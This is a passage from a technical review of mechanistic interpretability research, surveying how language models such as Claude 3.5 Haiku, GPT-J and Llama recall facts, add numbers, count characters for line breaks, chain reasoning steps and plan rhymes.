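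A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. The probes worked best between about half and four fifths of the way through the models, and less well on the input embeddings. This fits the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described. "Space Needle" spans several tokens and has no single embedding, so some earlier layers have to assemble its attributes. The geometric account could explain why the attributes are easy to extract after that, but how those layers look them up remains unexplained.

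### Deciding whether to answer

A model also needs a way to avoid inventing an answer when it has no fact to recall. The clearest evidence of how this works comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, but a familiar name suppresses them. Haiku says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Haiku claimed that Batkin plays chess.

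Lindsey and colleagues suggest that some hallucinations occur when a model recognises a person's name but can recall little else about the person, because the name is familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer. If they are right, whether the model answers depends partly on the name and not only on whether the model can retrieve the requested fact.

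## How models add and count

A model has to memorise facts one at a time, but addition follows a rule that covers every case. Researchers disagree about whether language models learn such a rule. Three research groups have analysed how models add small numbers. One describes the process as a rotation, another as a collection of rules of thumb, and the third as a set of parallel paths. This section uses the sum 36 + 59 to explain each account.

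### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to produce all the digits at once.

At a number's token, part of the residual stream grows steadily with the number, and other parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. The researchers model the stream as

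helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. With a single period T, this formula traces an ordinary helix, because the sine and cosine go round a circle while a moves along a line. With four periods, there are four circles and one shared line.

A model that stores numbers this way can add them by adding their angles on each circle, a method Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. The name comes from earlier research on very small transformers.

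| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The last circle already gives 95, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. On the circle with period 2, they are 180° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the circles protect against this kind of error. They found that a straight line fits GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), yet adding along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100. GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent of these right.

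In GPT-J, the computation has three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the final token.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

To test the formula, the researchers patched a number's helix into a prompt that contained a different number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, about 86 per cent of the 8.34 gained by patching the real state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the same size, so the formula misses some of the structure in the model's numbers.

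The main gap is in stage 2. Adding angles requires an identity such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

which multiplies a function of one number by a function of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does this.

The helix helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. On three of the helix's four circles, 85 and 105 have exactly the same angle as 95, so anything that promotes 95 through those circles also promotes 85 and 105. Failure to carry seems a less likely explanation, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the sum required carrying.

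### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons to explain how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add, subtract, multiply and divide. Most of the analysis was on Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs from about layer 16 onwards write the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of those MLP layers were enough for each operation.

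Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One in layer 24 activates for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond to a property of one number, such as being even, and pass this information to later layers. No single neuron has to determine the answer, because their effects combine. If one neuron promotes the numbers from 90 to 99 and another promotes numbers that end in 5, 95 is the only number that both promote.

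Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. This figure is a bit generous, because a neuron counted as a match if a little over 60 per cent of the prompts overlapped. The ablations are better evidence. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their heuristics fit the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

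More heuristics applied to the sums Llama 3 8B got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. The errors therefore don't seem to come from a shortage of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of sums.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It shows several paths running side by side.

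1. At each number, some features detect the final digit (6 or 9), some the exact number and some its rough size.
2. At the equals sign, "lookup" features respond to combinations. One is active when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and others respond to pairs of rough sizes.
3. The final-digit path activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The rough-size path activates features for sums near 92.
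4. Together they activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and Haiku answers "95".

The model needs something like step 2 because a feature cannot detect an exact sum directly from the two numbers. Let h(a, b) be a feature's total input for a + b, measured from its activation threshold, and suppose the feature should detect sums equal to 5. Since each number contributes separately,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

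If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the final digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Reversing the rough-size features did not affect the final-digit path. These results support the claim that the paths are separate, but they do not show that anyone can predict the exact digit a reversal will produce.

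### Do the three accounts conflict?

| Account | Main model | Unit | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | GPT-J | Directions in the residual stream | 86% of the patching effect for one number; fitted neuron inputs give about 75% of the performance of the real ones |
| Heuristics | Llama 3 8B | Neurons | Circuit faithfulness of 0.96; 91% of important neurons classified |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Interventions on one sum; no overall share |

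The percentages measure different things, so comparing them cannot establish which account is best. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 96 per cent measures how well the circuit works, and it would be the same whatever the neurons inside the circuit were doing.

The two accounts also make mostly the same predictions. A neuron that reads the circle with period 2 is a heuristic for even or odd numbers, and one that reads the circle with period 10 responds to final digits. Errors of 10 fit both accounts, because final-digit heuristics would also promote 85 and 105. In GPT-J, the inputs of the important neurons follow the helix's periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found the same connection in a Llama model, where addition uses few neurons, which fall into groups by period. Probes trained on addition could also steer the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts such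 as the months. So the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with numbers that the model stores as a helix.

The models still differ. Haiku has features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which the circles cannot describe. The helix for the sum also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this may be because Llama's MLPs multiply two signals together, which could allow other methods of addition. The models may also just have learned different things. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that several strategies work when each number is a single token. Which representation a model learns then depends on the optimiser in a random way.

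Haiku's lookup features might be a transcoder's way of representing a helix. The feature for 6 and 9 covers one patch of the two period-10 circles, where one angle is near 216° and the other near 324°. A hundred such features would cover every pair of final digits, and could replace the multiplication that nobody has found in GPT-J. The threshold argument shows that ordinary neurons also need an intermediate step, so that need is not an artifact of the transcoder. But the step could consist of smooth, overlapping waves that the transcoder splits into separate entries. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Reversing the final-digit features would disrupt the answer whether the underlying step is smooth or made of separate entries. A better test would be to train a transcoder on GPT-J, rotate only the period-10 circle, and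 see whether the lookup features switch abruptly or fade into one another.

### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows that separate features and a curve also both describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line. Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width, and the writer starts a new line when the next word won't fit. To predict these line breaks, Haiku receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains or how wide the page is. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku breaks the line.

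**Counting the characters.** Five attention heads in layer 0 estimate the number of characters in the line so far (R² = 0.93), and heads in layer 1 refine the estimate. Each layer 0 head attends to the preceding line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is in effect an estimated token count multiplied by the average token length, about four characters, and corrected for longer or shorter tokens. The heads shift their attention at different points in the line, so together they cover its whole length.

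**Storing the count.** The average states for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 41 and 42 clearly apart. Ten learned features divide up the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and combining the two or three active at a time closely reproduces the curve.

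**Comparing the count with the width.** The token for a line break stores the width of the line it ends, on a curve similar to the one for the character count. "Boundary heads" compare the current count with this width. Each head's QK matrix rotates one curve relative to the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Haiku uses several, each with a different offset.

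Late in the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier built this way scored 0.91 for predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed the count inside the model. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they made the replacement only in the six dimensions.

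They also made the model miscount by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting it drew their attention away from the preceding line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code or other delimiters.

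This is one of the fullest accounts of any behaviour in a production model. It covers the process from the lengths of individual tokens to the final decision, and some of it comes from the weights, since passing the two curves through a boundary head's QK matrix shows how they line up. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, and the "@@" experiment produced the kind of mistake that the account implies. The mechanism may be so clean because line breaking is common in training text and Haiku does it well.

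Gurnee and colleagues explain much less about how Haiku handles the words themselves. They traced the choice of the next word only through features, and did not explain how Haiku handles words of several tokens or several possible words of different lengths. They also did not work out how the model determines the line width when earlier lines have different lengths. It might use the longest line or an average of recent ones. They did not measure the faithfulness or completeness of the whole circuit.

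Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it and have looked for similar mechanisms in open models instead. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features that track position in the line, although their automatically generated labels often missed their role in counting. Larger models were not always better at the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's character counts. The fit was reasonable from 20 to 150 characters (R² = 0.69) but poor when the range extended to 300 (R² = 0.18). Fine-tuning the model to match the helix reduced its line-breaking error to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task did better, with an error of 4.6 characters, even though it hardly changed the fit to the helix.

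## How models reason in several steps

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would combine two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas, which never appears in the prompt, the bridge entity because it links the two facts. A language model might work out the bridge entity and then look up its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in training.

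### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" in two ways at once. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other is a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas.

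When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. Haiku therefore seems to process the two parts of the question along partly separate paths.

The strongest evidence for the Texas step comes from an experiment that replaced the Texas features with California ones. The researchers identified the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into the same mechanism.

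The swap shows that the bridge entity can control the answer, but not how much the shortcut, a direct association between the first entity and the answer, contributes when nobody intervenes. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes tests by Yang and colleagues in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the questions ruled out such shortcuts.

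### When the first step finishes too late

Models often know every fact in a chain but can't combine them. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J on questions that chain two, three or four facts. Their counts imply that when Llama 3 8B knew all the separate facts, it correctly answered 59 per cent of the two-fact questions and 41 per cent of the longer ones. The corresponding figures for GPT-J were 44 per cent for two facts, 27 per cent for three and 19 per cent for four.

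One explanation is that the model produces the bridge entity too late. A model normally looks up facts about a name in its early and middle layers, at the position of the name. It can't look up the capital of Texas until some layer has produced "Texas", and by then the layers that store the capital may already have run. Information only moves forward through a transformer's layers, so those earlier layers can't use "Texas" to look up the capital.

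Biran and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with an intervention called back-patching, which Pan and colleagues summarise. Suppose a model produces "Texas" at layer 20 but stores state capitals in layers 8 to 15 (the numbers are invented). The researcher copies the hidden state from layer 20 into layer 8 and reruns the model from there, so layers 8 to 15 receive a hidden state that contains "Texas". Back-patching corrected some wrong answers, and Biran and colleagues attribute many failures to a delayed first step.

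The delay can't explain every failure. Pan and colleagues also describe Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it, and cases where the bridge entity's logit was higher than the right answer's.

If the second lookup happens in later layers, editing a fact in an early layer may not affect it. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited facts in GPT-2 XL with ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer. The model then recalled the new fact 61.5 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 12.5 per cent of the questions that required reasoning with it. Fine-tuning only the components in the circuit for the whole chain raised accuracy on those questions to 49.0 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for fine-tuning across the whole model. However, the circuit search uses a prompt that already states the chain, so the editor must know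 in advance which chains the edit should support.

### Disagreement about the order of the steps

In GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues found some attention heads that mainly restored the bridge entity and others that mainly restored the final answer. The bridge-entity heads tended to be in earlier layers, as we would expect if the model takes the steps in order. But many heads contributed to both, so the steps are not cleanly separate.

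Liu and colleagues argue that this order does not hold in longer chains. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a different prompt, written to make the model describe that state. If the model then mentions Texas, the state contained information about Texas. The table shows the average first layer at which they could read the first bridge entity (at the last token of the subject's name) and the final answer (at the last token of the question).

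| Facts in the chain | Llama 3 8B, bridge entity | Llama 3 8B, answer | GPT-J, bridge entity | GPT-J, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

When a question requires Llama 3 8B to combine four facts, the answer can be read from the model's activations before the first bridge entity, which links the first fact to the second. If the model looked up the facts strictly one after another, the bridge entity would appear first. The result held when the researchers filtered out unreliable readings. They suggest that early layers recall many related entities at once, including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

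The averages only partly support this account. In GPT-J, the answer appears after the first bridge entity at every chain length, although the four-fact average covers only 42 questions. Across individual questions, though, Liu and colleagues report that inversions become more common as chains get longer. Because a state may contain an answer that the model doesn't use, they also replaced individual states with noisy versions. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers did more harm at the end of the question than at the subject, and the harm grew with the length of the chain. In Llama 3 8B, damage mattered much less at the end of the question than at the subject. The early answer therefore seems to have the least influence in Llama 3 8B, where the inversion is clearest.

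The researchers found no inversion on two-fact questions, so their results do not conflict with the Dallas experiment or with Biran and colleagues' explanation. Longer chains may give a model more chances to guess the answer from associations before the lookups finish.

### Finding a path through a tree

Memorised associations are less of a problem when the prompt supplies all the information. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find a path through a tree, and Pan and colleagues describe the algorithm they recovered from it.

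Suppose the transformer has to get from 1 to 5 in a tree with branches from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. It works backwards from the goal, from 5 to 4, then to 3, then to 1, which shows that the first step should be to 3. If it searched forwards, it would have to choose between 2 and 3 without knowing where they lead. Attention heads called deduction heads climb one level of the tree per layer.

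The number of layers limits how far the model can climb. The model partly overcomes this limit by using other token positions as working memory, where it traces separate sections of the path in parallel. When that isn't enough, it uses a heuristic that looks one step ahead.

Larger models face the same limit, even with many more layers. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems that need more sequential steps as the input grows. The result applies to a model that has to answer immediately.

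### What written reasoning changes

A model can do more steps in sequence if it writes them out, a method called chain of thought. Each new token goes through every layer. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of the text, and the model can start looking up the state's capital in the first layer.

After fine-tuning on invented facts, Llama 3 8B answered every question about a single fact correctly. On questions that combined two facts, it did well when it wrote out its reasoning but got none right when it didn't.

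Written reasoning also changes what a circuit can explain. Most of the circuits described so far account for one token, which here might be one step or only part of one. If x is the question, r₁ to r_n are the written steps and y is the answer, the probability of the whole response is

p(r₁, …, r_n, y | x) = p(r₁ | x) · p(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · p(y | x, r₁, …, r_n).

The model produces each token in a separate run, and later runs depend on the tokens from earlier ones. If every step had a 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 50 steps would be entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A complete account must explain each kind of step and how the model carries results from one to the next. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) identified "iteration heads", which carry some of these results by attending to the model's earlier output, for example to "Step 4" when the model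 is about to write "Step 5".

A model's written reasoning may leave out part of its computation. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Dutta and colleagues in which Llama 2 worked toward an answer both through the written steps and directly from the question. In another study, models solved some complex problems after generating only dots in place of reasoning. Extra tokens can therefore help by giving the model more computation, even when they contain no information about the problem.

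### A circuit for written deductions

Hong and colleagues have published a circuit for propositional logic (rules such as "A implies B"), and Kim and colleagues have published one for syllogisms. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) point out that earlier circuit studies mostly dealt with simple inputs and outputs. They looked for a circuit that works across several written steps.

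The prompts begin with solved examples in a compact notation, followed by the facts and rules of a new problem. For example, the facts might be A, F and K, and the rules might be that A implies D and that F and K together imply E. At each step, the model writes the facts it will use, the rule that applies and the conclusion that follows.

Four models with 4 to about 14 billion parameters predicted most tokens with high confidence. Their uncertainty was mainly about which fact to select, whether to add another fact, and which rule to use. The choice of fact also depends on the search strategy in the solved examples. A breadth-first search, which explores nearby possibilities before going deeper, might select A, while a depth-first search would select F.

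Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact, a rule or the search strategy and used activation patching to find the heads that responded. They call some of these heads "reading heads", because they pick up facts and rules from the prompt, mostly in earlier layers. Later "decision heads" use this information in a consistent order:

1. Heads in the middle layers match the conditions of the rules against the known facts.
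2. Other heads apply the search strategy.
3. Later heads select a fact and a rule.
4. The last group decides whether to add another fact.

In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. However, many heads have several functions. For example, heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 read both facts and rules.

Ablating the three groups of heads, about 3 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy of the models' reasoning steps to nearly zero. Ablating the same number of random heads did far less damage. On two established logic benchmarks, ablating the three groups reduced Phi-4's accuracy to 44.6 per cent on the one with two possible answers and 29.2 per cent on the one with three, both close to guessing. Phi-4 still wrote in the right format, but its reasoning no longer made sense.

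Removing all three groups of heads also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so these heads aren't only for deduction. The loss was considerably larger than from removing random heads, although the paper's introduction calls it slight. The researchers used zero ablation, which can do damage of its own, and left the MLP layers out of the analysis. Their experiments show that the models need these heads for deduction, but not that the heads are enough on their own.

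### Competing heads in longer chains

Models make more mistakes as their written chains of reasoning get longer, even when every step requires the same skill. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* that a few kinds of error account for most of the decline. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to keep track of up to 50 actions by named people. On the longest problems, 78.6 per cent of its errors came from recalling the wrong name.

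Li and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions at the tokens where these errors occur. Of the ten heads that write the answer most strongly, six were the same in both cases. When the model was wrong, the right answer was still available inside it. In the output of two of these heads, the right answer ranked about fourth among all tokens on average, while the wrong one ranked second or third.

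Among the heads that influence the answer indirectly, almost none mattered for both right and wrong answers, apart from some basic heads that every prediction needs. Ablating certain single heads that mattered for wrong answers raised the probability of the right answer by about 0.6 on average, and did little harm to predictions that were already right. The corrected predictions depended on nearly the same heads as predictions that had been right from the start.

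Li and colleagues conclude that a correct mechanism competes with an incorrect one. But three of the four heads with the largest effects are in the first layer, where they process the tokens before the model has computed any intermediate results, so they are unlikely to carry out a wrong line of reasoning on their own. They may instead supply information that causes errors in later heads on these problems.

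The effect is still useful. The researchers trained a small model to choose which heads to ablate whenever Qwen2.5-7B was uncertain about a token. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks from 41.7 to 48.5 per cent, and choosing heads at random worked less well on the tasks where they compared the two methods. Giving the system the exact locations of the errors raised accuracy to 61.3 per cent. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, from 80.5 to 82.1 per cent, partly because it already did very well on several tasks.

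Longer chains may make the competition stronger, as Li and colleagues hypothesize, but none of this shows that they do. Longer problems also contain more names and numbers to confuse, and give the model more chances to make the same mistake.

### A shared format for intermediate results

When Haiku works out "Texas" as a step towards "Austin", several later components may use that result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present evidence that Claude models keep such concepts in a shared format. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes such information in people as what they can report and deliberately reason with. The researchers take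 no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

They looked for representations that a model could put into words. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ. For each layer, they measured how a small change in this state affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, then averaged the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

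The researchers read a state by multiplying it by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the ones the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in these readings but not in the prompt or the answer. The J-space is the set of states that combine a small number of these word directions.

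With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex internal reasoning. The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model.

The J-space isn't a circuit, because it doesn't specify which components produce a behaviour or how they connect. Many circuits can write to it and read from it. The averaging also removes the details of how the model uses a concept on a given prompt, which a circuit would explain. If "Texas" appears in the J-space, researchers still have to find the components that put it there and those that use it to retrieve "Austin".

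In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) looked for part of that process in open models. In the main task, a model has to recognise the language of a passage and then convert it using a table, such as "Spanish → 7". Other versions keep the same passage but ask a question that doesn't require knowing the language. In Qwen3.6-27B, a linear classifier could detect the language at the end of the prompt in every version, but the language was more visible in the J-space readings when the task required it.

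Patching showed that attention brings the language to this position mainly in the middle layers. Patching at layer 39 transferred at least 17 times as much of the language as patching at any point before the middle layers. This peak was much sharper when the task required the language. The peak mostly disappeared under another measure, which barely distinguishes words near the top of the ranking.

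Mazaheri's experiments show where the language arrives but not how it gets there from the passage, so Mazaheri does not claim to have found the circuit that writes to the J-space. The experiments also show that a concept's visibility in the J-space is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Three components changed the readings by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of more than seven.

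## How models plan ahead

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have improvised, writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it may have planned, choosing "rabbit" before it began the line and writing towards it. The couplet looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which happened.

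*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for planning that the model does not write out:

- Forward planning: the model represents a later word (or concept) before it is due, and this representation causes the model to write that word.
- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the first condition holds. The second condition fails because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the words leading up to the answer. Reading a future word out of a model's activations satisfies neither condition. For example, a classifier could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even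 though the task needs no plan.

### Rhymes chosen at the line break

The attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for "rabbit" suggests that Haiku plans its rhymes, because much of the influence came from the token for the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the researchers had set out to show that Haiku does not plan its rhymes.

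1. Features at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. At the line break, these activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Just before the last word of the second line, the candidate features activate others that promote "rabbit" as the next word.

To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word changed only when that token was the line break.

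The evidence for backward planning comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" produced a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". Activating "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One published example counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

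The injections show that Haiku can write towards a word inserted at the line break, but not how often it places one there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku does not always plan. They tested different positions in only one poem.

### Small models improvise the same couplet

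In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They look for a feature that promotes a future word, then suppress that feature. They count the feature as a plan if suppressing it changes the next word and at least one word after that, and removes the future word from the text.

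No feature passed the test before the last word. The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion ("had to grab", "must"). Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the end, so the model seems to have combined sound and meaning when it needed the rhyme. However, the procedure requires a feature that promotes the exact word, so it would miss planning in a model that stored only the sound "-it" and wrote towards any word with that ending.

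*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed the features for the expected rhyme, injected "around" at the line break and let the model write the next line. The model began 703 of 720 lines with "around", but the rhyme at the end did not change to match. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme.

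This failure could mean that Jacopin injected the wrong kind of feature, since the search selected features that promote particular words. A second experiment used no features. Jacopin took two poems identical except for the last word before the line break, and copied the whole residual stream at the line break from one to the other, at every layer. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. The experiment could have detected a switching rate of about 1.4 per cent, so the line break has almost no control over the rhyme in this model. The two residual streams did differ, however, so the line break carried some information about the word before it.

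### Information that a model holds but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the model's state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier on average. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did much better in couplets than in ordinary text, where they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

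The probes also did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, and the gap grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, it was clearly above zero in the largest models but not in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Ma and Rui then patched activations between pairs of prompts, such as a line ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". The table shows how often the completed couplet switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

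| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. In the other models, the probes may have worked because attention copies the previous word's sound to the line break, even though no later computation uses it. Tokenization can't explain the difference. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma doesn't rely on the line break either.

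Patching one layer at a time showed where in Gemma 3 27B the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the early layers, only the last word mattered. Around layer 30, its influence dropped sharply and the line break's influence rose, reaching 63 per cent at layer 33.

Five attention heads (28.14, 28.15, 28.29, 30.4 and 30.5) carry most of this information. Ma and Rui chose them because they attend most strongly from the line break to the last word. Path patching through these five heads alone switched the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent as often as replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads or MLP layers had no effect.

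It is fairly clear that the five heads form a circuit for moving the rhyme, but less clear that they carry a plan in the sense of the Haiku study. Ma and Rui did not test backward planning, because they counted only the final rhyme and their prompts already contained the first few words of the second line. The information that reaches the line break may also be the sound to match rather than a chosen word such as "rabbit". The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

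### How small can a model be and still plan?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a very different conclusion, that planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using a steering vector for each pair of rhymes:

v = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the original rhyme)

They added v to the residual stream at one token near the end of the first line. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

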